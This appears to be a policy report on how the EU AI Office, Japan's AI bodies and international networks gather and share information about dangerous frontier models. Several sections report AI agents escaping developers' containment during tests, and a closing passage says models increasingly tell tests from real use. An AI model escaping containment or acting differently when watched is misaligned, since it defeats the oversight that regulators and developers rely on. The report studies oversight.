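The EU's civil-society seats are on the advisory forum. The European Commission's *Article 67* requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members and, among the commercial ones, between small companies and others. The Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cyber-security agency ENISA, and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

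On 16 November 2026 the forum's members elected two co-chairs, neither from a frontier developer. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos, of the Portuguese data analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. Two days later, Lázaro Cabrera spoke to the AI Board about the forum's work. The civil liberties groups that the US Super Intelligence Force promised to consult have no comparable position.

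An advisory forum member's position is weaker than it looks, because Article 67 provides for the forum to give opinions only when the Board or the Commission asks for one. Members who thought the AI Office was neglecting a dangerous model could raise it in a meeting or in the annual report, which the forum must publish. But the model might have been on sale for a year by the time the report came out.

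The forum is also too large to examine evidence as a group. At its November meeting, the AI Office proposed subjects for advice, and members split into smaller groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Subgroups could do more detailed work, but Article 67 gives members no right to see developers' confidential documents, so their advice on a particular model would have to rely on public information and their own research.

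### How information about a model travels

In the water-plant case, the developer's test result would probably not count as a serious incident. The Act uses that term for failures that lead to harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and nobody has attacked a plant yet. The finding belongs in the risk assessment that Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk. The AI Office can demand this assessment, but it would need a reason to request it.

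If an AI agent escaped from a test and shut down the controllers at a real plant, Article 55 would require the developer to report the serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". An EU code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The developer must also inform national authorities, but only "as appropriate", so a company could report to the AI Office alone.

If the report raises questions, the AI Office can send a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

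If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and require access to it, including to source code. It can then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. By contrast, CAISI and AISI need a developer's agreement to begin testing.

The Act's power to inspect premises is narrower. According to Mondaq, it covers AI systems for which the AI Office has sole responsibility, including products that a developer builds on its own model. Officials could therefore visit a company about its chatbot but would rely on documents and technical access for the underlying model, even though the same engineers may well work on both.

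The AI Office can also receive information from people other than developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers and contractors can report anonymously, follow the progress of their report and answer further questions. This partly meets the need to respond to people who send information. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its developer. The public has a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

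#### What national authorities can see

National authorities receive less information than the AI Office does. When the office acts on a panel alert, it must inform the Board of its measures. A national representative on the Board would therefore learn that the office had questioned a company, but this rule does not require the office to share the company's reply.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help when it is investigating a high-risk product and cannot get information about the model inside it. The Office then has at most 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. That limit is reasonable for checking a product's compliance but would be far too long for a water company whose controllers are under attack.

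Article 78 sets the confidentiality rules for all information exchanged through these channels. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, including the panel's experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the conduct of investigations, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it against intrusion and delete it when they no longer need it.

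The article does not affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, so confidentiality alone should not stop the AI Office from alerting a national cyber agency to the controller problem. But it does not require the office to send the alert. Someone there would have to recognise what the finding meant for water plants and know whom to call.

Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. This may not help much with frontier models, because AISI and CAISI, the obvious partners in Britain and the United States, are not regulators.

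### Leaving out national security

The Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, and it exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model on general sale remains covered even if an army also uses it. The exemption therefore frees few frontier developers from their duties, but it greatly affects which parts of government take part in oversight.

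No intelligence or defence agency has a permanent seat on the Board. The Act does not require these agencies to share what they know, and the EU treaties allow a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests. The Board could invite a national intelligence service to a meeting about the water plants, but only if somebody already suspected the service had something to contribute.

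The only permanent seat for a cyber-security agency is ENISA's seat in the advisory forum. ENISA would be a natural recipient of the controller finding, but the forum's 174 members have no right to see it. The AI Office can contact ENISA directly, and probably does.

There are good reasons to exclude intelligence agencies from the Board. Governments guard intelligence closely, and many would probably have rejected a law that gave the Commission access to it. The Board may also find it easier to work with civil society without these agencies. The result is almost the reverse of the American arrangement, which gives the NSA a leading role but no power to compel developers.

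### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it got them. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

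Accounts differ on the number of companies. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the copyright set alone. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said there were about ten companies in the safety set and about twenty in the copyright set. Her figures fit better with the total of just over 30 that the news agency dpa gives in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She also said that the requests came with guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model.

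On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel about the models that had escaped their developers' control that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient, so it made formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions.

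The panel had contributed to these. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether each breakout had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. These are good questions, because a list of every breakout could show a pattern that is not visible in separate incident reports.

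In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the office needed such a list. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but the reports gave no overall view, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, which a duty to report cannot fix.

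The episode is mixed evidence for compulsory reporting. Reports did arrive, and the office could insist on more when they were inadequate. But nearly four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face in July and the detailed questions in November, and on 9 November the office was still analysing the answers to its August requests. So far no company has publicly changed a model's release or its own security as a result, although the companies may have made such changes privately after talking to the office.

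Virkkunen named only two recipients of the November questions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October she had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. An industry-wide pattern would be hard to see from two companies' answers.

#### Does the Act cover tests?

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Office can pursue these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

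The official's reading makes practical sense, because a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. It also has some support in the text, since the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and a company could argue that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world trial. The EU's courts may have to decide.

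For now, the dispute gives developers a reason to be careful about what they admit. The office that receives their incident reports also prepares the case for a fine, and the Act lacks protections like those the EU gives aviation reports. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice, which includes incident reporting, so it would be embarrassing for them to refuse to report on technical grounds.

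### Late appointments and limited capacity

The Commission opened its search for panel members in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed it on 14 September. It appointed the panel and the forum on 1 June 2026. Developers' duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so for ten months there was no panel to warn about those models.

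In the Commission's defence, the panel was in place two months before the AI Office could start enforcing those duties in August 2026. Checking the interests of 60 people while meeting nationality and gender quotas also takes time. But the bodies then needed months to organise themselves. The forum first met on 19 June and adopted its rules in November. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still defining its initial work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

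Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, thinks the problem goes beyond the advisers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his complaint that the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast developments and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The same newsletter cites a New York Times finding that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. They have to read answers from some of the world's richest companies, prepare evaluations and liaise with the panel.

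Virkkunen has replied that requests for information are always the first step and that formal investigations remain possible. She has also pointed out that evaluating advanced models takes time, talent and expertise, which is an argument for more staff. The panel helps make up for the staff shortage, though its members advise alongside other jobs.

Industry's influence is harder to judge. The forum's balance rule and its two co-chairs are good safeguards against companies outnumbering everyone else, but companies have other ways to reach the AI Office. Those that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models belong to a separate Signatory Taskforce, which had met at least four times by the autumn of 2026, twice as often as the forum. Signatories need a place to discuss how the code works in practice, but civil society has no equivalent place to discuss whether the code is demanding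 enough.

The last weakness is in the member states. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that governments should designate national enforcement bodies and give them enough resources, and the Board was still discussing their appointment at its November meeting. These bodies matter less for frontier models than for most of the Act, because the AI Office oversees the developers directly. Their role grows once the office has information to pass on, because someone in each country would still have to find the water plants and make sure they replaced the controllers.

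## Japan: a headquarters of all ministers and a safety institute shared by ministries

Police, defence and national-security officials sit on several of Japan's AI bodies, whereas no intelligence or defence agency has a permanent seat on the EU's AI Board. The EU can compel developers to answer its questions, but a developer that ignores the Japanese government's questions faces no penalty under Japan's AI law, which the government wants to change in 2027.

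The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of all ministers and is led by the Prime Minister, sets policy. Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which twelve ministries and agencies steer jointly with five research bodies, does the technical work. Other groups of officials connect the Headquarters and the institute.

| Body | Members | Who leads it | Secretariat | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
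| AI Strategic Headquarters | All ministers | Prime Minister | Cabinet Office | Five between September 2025 and July 2026 |
| AI Strategy Promotion Council | Senior officials from across government | Minister for AI strategy | Cabinet Office | As needed; a group of more junior officials prepares its work |
| J-AISI's council of ministries | Mostly bureau heads, and the heads of the research bodies | No chair named in its charter | Cabinet Office | Three between February 2024 and March 2025 |
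| J-AISI's steering committee | Mostly division heads, and the research bodies | J-AISI's director | J-AISI | About monthly, under its charter |
| The steering committee's working-level group | The Cabinet Office, three ministries and J-AISI staff | Not specified | J-AISI | About weekly, under its charter |

### The headquarters

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) gives two reasons for the Act in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people worry about the risks. The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, and the headquarters held its first meeting eleven days later. The meeting lasted twenty minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of proceedings, *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025).

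The fifth meeting, on 10 July 2026, lasted ten minutes. Ministers approved a new national AI plan without changes, thirteen ministers and deputies made statements, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave a speech. The statements in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第５回）議事概要* (2026) would take longer than ten minutes to read aloud, so ministers probably submitted some of them in writing. Three of the thirteen raised cyber-security risks from AI. Most of the others described how AI would help their own sectors. The agriculture minister, for example, mentioned smart forestry machines. The finance, transport and defence ministers sent deputies.

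A ten-minute meeting can only approve what officials have already agreed. Officials do much of that preparation in the AI Strategy Promotion Council. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025) lists the council's members, who include the National Cybersecurity Office, the heads of two police bureaus and the National Security Secretariat, which serves the Prime Minister. The competition, data protection, consumer and financial regulators are also members, as are the Casino Regulatory Commission and the Imperial Household Agency.

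With so many members, the council has little time for each subject. About forty officials attended its hour-long preparatory meeting on 7 April 2026, which covered a plan to strengthen J-AISI. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026), record that ministries asked questions about the plan but not what the questions were. At the previous preparatory meeting, the Cabinet Office allotted J-AISI twenty minutes for a presentation and five for questions.

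### J-AISI and its council of ministries

The government founded J-AISI on 14 February 2024 and placed it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) lists the twelve members from government:

- the Cabinet Office and the Cabinet Secretariat, which sends both the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office;
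- the National Police Agency and the Digital Agency;
- the ministries of defence, foreign affairs, internal affairs, economy, education, health, agriculture and transport.

The research bodies are the host agency, the natural-sciences institute RIKEN, and national institutes for communications technology, informatics and industrial technology. The council's founding charter, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (2024), does not list the health, agriculture and transport ministries, but they were taking part by March 2025.

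The council's job is to work out the government's policy on AI safety. The charter names no chair and leaves members to agree on any procedure it does not cover. At the council's third meeting, held online for an hour in March 2025, J-AISI presented its guides and its plans for the next year. Ministries then commented, but the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025) does not record their comments or any decision.

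J-AISI's steering committee is closer to the work. Its charter, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), gives seats to the national-security and cyber-security offices and to officials who handle cyber matters for the police and the defence ministry. None of these four belongs to the group that meets about weekly, so if J-AISI learned that a model could write attack code for water plants, they might not hear of it until the next monthly meeting. The charter lets the weekly group invite other agencies, but someone would first have to recognise that the finding concerned them.

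J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo Holdings. In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, some of whom also worked for other bodies. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), from the same month, states that J-AISI could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and that it did not analyse models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. It had only produced guides for companies. Japan's national laboratories had relevant expertise, but J-AISI had not managed to direct their work. Instead it used their results and issued some of them under its own name.

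The Cabinet Office blames a shortage of money and staff. The admission is unusual, though the Cabinet Office had an interest in making it because the same paper sets out plans for a larger institute. The Japanese institute could not yet tell its member ministries much about a model, whereas TRAINS, which includes many of the same kinds of agency, has members with laboratories and testers who can examine one.

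### Outside experts

Outsiders have most of their influence through an expert panel under the headquarters, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026), fourteen members attended a two-hour meeting in April 2026, including a law professor, practising lawyers, company executives and Murakami. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, attended both that meeting and another two-hour meeting in June, which officials from the police and the National Cybersecurity Office observed. The experts therefore had much more time with Onoda than the other ministers had at the headquarters.

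None of the members who attended either meeting came from a consumer or civil-liberties organisation. Some of the academics study AI's effects on society and can raise these concerns, but they aren't accountable to a membership. Companies are better placed to raise their own concerns. The panel includes a co-founder of Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. According to SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진…위반 시 벌칙 신설*, a Korean report of an article in the Mainichi newspaper, the working group that has been revising the AI Promotion Act also heard from the Japanese arms of OpenAI and Anthropic behind closed doors in November.

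### What the Act lets the government ask

The Act gives the government soft powers, which are summarised in a minister's slides published in July 2025 by Japan's foreign press centre (FPCJ, 2025). The government may collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and conduct surveys. It may then give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures.

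The Act sets no penalty for breaching this duty. If a company refuses a request, officials can repeat it, give non-binding advice, or look for another law that applies, such as one on personal data or copyright. The Act also provides for the government to inform the public, so a ministry could perhaps pressure a company by publicising its refusal. This would work best on a company that sells to Japanese consumers and cares about its reputation in Japan.

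A draft outline for amending the Act acknowledges that some providers did not cooperate with the government's surveys, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which relays an account by the website Startup Fortune. It gives neither the number of refusals nor the companies' names. Even so, this is the best evidence on whether the duty to cooperate works, because it comes from a government that had chosen to rely on that duty.

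The surveys also have a narrow focus. The Cabinet Office expects J-AISI to give technical help with surveys under Article 16 of the Act, on subjects such as deepfakes, intellectual property infringement and discrimination in hiring. In the water-plant case, no one's rights have been infringed yet. The developer would have no specific duty to report its test result, so the government could ask about the attack code only after hearing about it.

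### The response to models with advanced cyber skills

Project YATA-Shield is the clearest case of Japanese ministries acting together on frontier models. It prepares the country for cyberattacks that use advanced AI. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, described it at the headquarters' July meeting. The National Cybersecurity Office leads the project and uses several AI models to look for weaknesses in important government systems. The government is also strengthening its links with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, and the internal affairs minister listed protecting telecoms networks among his ministry's tasks.

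Unlike the council of ministries, the project has a lead agency and a definite task. But Matsumoto did not say how many weaknesses were found or fixed, so the results can't be compared with the thousand or more that Britain reported from its pilots.

Japan has less control over who gets the models. At a June 2026 press conference transcribed by Mondo Visione, the finance minister discussed the access that some large Japanese financial institutions had obtained to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but would not name them because the arrangement was between private companies. To show that the access mattered, the minister noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had found the model exceeded a certain threshold. Two months earlier, the Cabinet Office had concluded that Japan's own institute could not do such an evaluation.

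J-AISI signed a memorandum with one leading developer, Anthropic, in October 2025, on the day the company's chief executive met Takaichi. J-AISI and Anthropic agreed to share information about evaluation methods, develop tests and exchange views on where AI is heading. The Cabinet Office's summary of the terms does not mention access to unreleased models. The Cabinet Office hopes that J-AISI will later evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda.

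### From surveys to penalties

At the July meeting, Takaichi announced a review of the AI Promotion Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. A government panel outlined a bill on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* describes the state's current authority as weak and links the bill to a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The new duties would cover only high-performance services, including those of foreign companies, that could cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan. According to Infobae, providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. They would also have to tell the government when they detect serious harm or a specific risk of it.

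The second duty might cover the water-plant finding, which the EU's definition of a serious incident probably does not. But a company could argue that a model's ability to write attack code is not a specific risk until somebody tries to use it, or that a model still in testing has no Japanese users. The deadline is undecided, and the outline mentions both 15 days, as in California, and 72 hours, as in laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois.

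A company that fell short would first get a recommendation. If it ignored the recommendation without good reason, the government could issue an order. Only a company that disobeyed the order or refused a request for a report would face a penalty. The newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen, about $627,000, though the official outline names no amount. Such a fine would be much smaller than the EU's maximum of at least €15 million, and OpenAI or Google would hardly notice it. A formal order might have more effect, since banks and public bodies may not want to buy from a company that is defying one.

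J-AISI might carry out technical investigations under the new law. This would bring more expertise to the government's questions, but it might also make Anthropic less candid with the institute under their memorandum, a problem CAISI also has.

### Does a seat for every minister secure cooperation?

When ministries guard their own territory, a decision that all ministers have approved is harder for any one of them to obstruct. J-AISI's expansion lends this some support. At the headquarters' meeting in December 2025, Takaichi told Onoda and the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to expand the institute towards 200 people, as in Britain, with staff from every ministry. By mid-February officials were asking ministries for secondees and planned for thirteen, three of whom would work on AI security and national security. A supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute,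 compared with 380 million yen the year before.

The headquarters deserves only part of the credit, because a committee of the ruling party had also called for secondees from every ministry. The Cabinet Office cites both the party and the Prime Minister as reasons for its request. The Cabinet Office aims for 60 staff in the first year and 100 within three years, half the number Takaichi ordered.

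The opposite worry, that nobody is responsible when everyone is involved, applies more to J-AISI than to the headquarters. Two ministries supervise the agency that hosts the institute, the Cabinet Office runs the council that sets its policy, and a director with another job chairs its steering committee. If J-AISI missed a dangerous model, each could plausibly blame another. The Cabinet Office wants to become a joint supervisor, which would require a change in the law. Joint supervision would connect the institute more closely to the headquarters, but a third supervisor could blur responsibility further unless one of the three clearly took the lead.

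Despite the number of bodies, some subjects still have no place for discussion. When the Cabinet Office consulted experts and agencies about J-AISI's future, one participant was concerned that no forum existed for deciding Japan's position in international cooperation on AI safety. Another wanted a regular forum where the research bodies could speak frankly.

Japan's ministers seem to have cooperated best when the Prime Minister gave a task to one or two of them by name, or when one agency led, as in YATA-Shield. Wide membership may have made it easier for the others to go along, but it doesn't determine who does the work. The government has not yet publicly put anyone in charge of handling warnings about a particular model. The Cabinet Office plans for J-AISI to collect incident information and share it with the National Cybersecurity Office, the National Security Secretariat, the defence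 and economy ministries and others. Officials were to spend the first year working out how to do this. The bill would make developers report to the government, but press accounts of the outline do not identify which office would receive the reports and have to act on them.

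## International advisory bodies and what they can tell a national one

National oversight bodies such as Japan's can also draw on international cooperation, which takes four main forms: a scientific report that began at a summit, a network of national testing institutes, a United Nations panel, and closed meetings between security allies. None can give orders to a government or a developer, so their value depends on what information they provide and who receives it.

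| Body | Members | Secretariat | Information it handles | Effect on a national decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mila, a Canadian research institute | Published research | None found |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Britain has coordinated it since December 2025 | Test methods, and results that members pool before publishing | Two institutes ran a further test; no policy decision found |
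| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | UN digital office, with two other UN agencies | Published research on non-military AI | None found |
| Five Eyes ministers | Home affairs, interior and security ministers of five countries | Not named; Australia chaired in 2026 | Probably some classified material | None found |

The last column is only weak evidence that these bodies have no influence, because ministers often don't name the reports behind their decisions, and decisions based on classified material may never become public.

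### Two reports built on published research

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's scientific panel, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. Government-nominated advisers give only technical feedback, and the report contains no policy recommendations. The printed list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States.

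Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work at AISI. Britain therefore has staff who see the drafts and know the writers, although the writers have full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also review drafts, as do civil-society organisations. But the report synthesises existing research, so in the water-plant case readers might learn that models are getting better at writing attack code, but not that one had just succeeded.

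The UN panel has much the same limitation. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to Lokmat Times' *UN Chief says newly appointed AI panel to provide insights*. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations allows no more than two members of any nationality and does not review the panel's findings.

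The panel's first report, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), came out in July and states that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel is probably most useful to those countries, since a government without a testing institute may have no better source of independent advice. Britain and the United States can learn more from their own testers.

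The UN calls the panel an "early-warning system", but it is hard to give early warning in an annual report. The July report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be three to eight times longer by the next report. The panel can respond faster through the short briefs on particular subjects that it has started to publish. The Safety Report has the same timing problem. Its 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic previewed Mythos.

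The UN panel must present its findings at every Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that also has no regulatory powers. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The chairs of the first Dialogue reported that governments still disagreed about the scope and priorities of AI governance. Diplomats will hear the findings there, but someone still has to pass them to the officials who deal with developers. Japan has an informal route because Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert panel under its AI headquarters and is also a member of the UN panel.

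### The network of institutes

National AI institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing and announced that the UK would coordinate the network.

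So far, the clearest influence has been that of a national institute on the network. NIST (2026) wrote that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that when members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first joint guidance, which builds on a NIST document.

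The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. The auditors whom US developers agreed to hire under the White House Accord could use it, since the Accord sets no common test method.

### A joint test from start to finish

The institutes' third joint exercise, which examined AI agents in 2025, shows what members share in practice. Every member of the network except the United States is listed as a participant. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber security.

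*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's part worked. The testers took most of their tasks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten more about fraud. The testers turned questions for chatbots into instructions for agents, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". The agents used simulated tools so that they could do no real damage. In one task, the agent had to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave the password out or ask the user what to do.

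Participants translated the material from English into eight languages. Singapore then tested two models on it. Two other models judged the results, which people in the participating countries also checked. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a scale of about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools.

The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did something harmful, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, couldn't work the tools.

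The finding about the AI judges is more useful to an institute short of staff. The judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages, so an institute that relied on them alone would risk passing unsafe agents.

For the cyber security part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on public hacking tests and varied the settings. Doubling the text an agent could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their abilities.

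#### What the institutes shared

Participants divided up the translation, testing and analysis. In the cyber part, institutes that had not run the tests, such as Canada's and Kenya's, read transcripts of what the agents did. The public received the methods and overall results, with the models identified only by letters.

The participants said they cared more about how to test agents than about how the models scored. Their results can help a national institute design better tests, but an outside regulator could not use them to find out which product leaks passwords. Because the exercise relied mostly on public test sets, it doesn't show that the institutes would share results on an unreleased model or a new way to attack water plants.

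The best-documented case of the joint exercise affecting a national choice is a follow-up study by Singapore and South Korea. During the exercise, testers noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes investigated this in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using 12 routine tasks such as preparing for a new employee. They agreed on the criteria but built separate test environments to see whether the environment affected the findings. The exercise influenced what the institutes chose to research, but no case was found of a government restricting a model because of a joint test.

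France's institute has since advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The third exercise was mainly for the institutes, which was reasonable while they were still learning to test agents. A later exercise could have a named regulator as its audience from the start.

Joint work may also help in an emergency. AI Safety Asia (2026), which held a session on AI crises at India's AI summit, argues that working together builds the trust regulators need to "pick up the phone" and compare what they know. This is plausible, since officials are more likely to call someone they have worked with, but AI Safety Asia gives no example of such a call about AI.

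### The Five Eyes ministers

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence as the Five Eyes. Their home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", with the stated aim of supporting secure innovation and strengthening cyber security.

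The ministers only discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny. They also shared lessons from exercises in which officials talked through an imagined AI crisis. The communiqué does not define "timely", specify who should get access or commit any government to share its test results with the others.

The commitment was soon tested when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until after a US review. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

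The American position does not strictly contradict the communiqué, because access after a US review might still count as timely. But the communiqué evidently did not settle the order in which allies get a model.

The *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué* (New Zealand government, 2024) includes a section on AI's national security risks. In June 2026, the five countries' cyber agencies issued their own statement urging organisations to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks*, 2026).

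A smaller agreement may do more to move test results. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes (UK Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), provides for sharing through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". If AISI found that a model could attack water-plant controllers, it could send Canada the technical details over a secure channel. Kenya and Singapore belong to the network of institutes but not to the Five Eyes, so they would need another arrangement to get the same details.

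### Two plans: a US-China channel and a G20 compact

The United States and China began a dialogue on AI around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82*. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that the plans include a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. For this to work, each side would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and the agreement alone doesn't show that either will.

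Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so a compact he would sign may have to be vague.

### Seats, observers and a duty to respond

A national body can give an international one a seat, let it send an observer, or accept a duty to respond to its reports. A seat provides the most contact. If officials asked about water plants, for example, the international body's representative could tell them at once what other countries had found.

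But it is not clear who would fill the seat. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, and the Safety Report's advisers only comment on its text. A cabinet committee is for ministers, and everyone in a group that discusses classified tests would need clearance. The Five Eyes countries hardly need a seat, because their ministers can take what they learn directly to their own governments.

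Observer status is easier to grant, because an observer can leave for confidential items. The European Data Protection Supervisor already attends the EU's AI Board as an observer. Someone from the network of institutes could do the same when a national body discusses how to test a model.

Some people and organisations already make this connection without a formal role. The AI Office helped run the joint cyber tests and provides the AI Board's secretariat. Akiko Murakami, who directs Japan's institute, contributed to the joint exercise and attends the government's expert panel. These informal links cost nothing, but they may disappear when someone changes jobs.

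A duty to respond would require a government to publish, within a set time, either what it intends to do about a report or why it will do nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar duty towards its chemicals committee. None of the national AI bodies examined so far is known to have such a duty towards an international body.

The two scientific reports make no recommendations, so the duty to reply would have to apply to their findings. Bengio and colleagues warn, for example, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. A government could be required to state whether its institute had checked for this. Officials might send an empty reply, but legislators and journalists could then ask about it.

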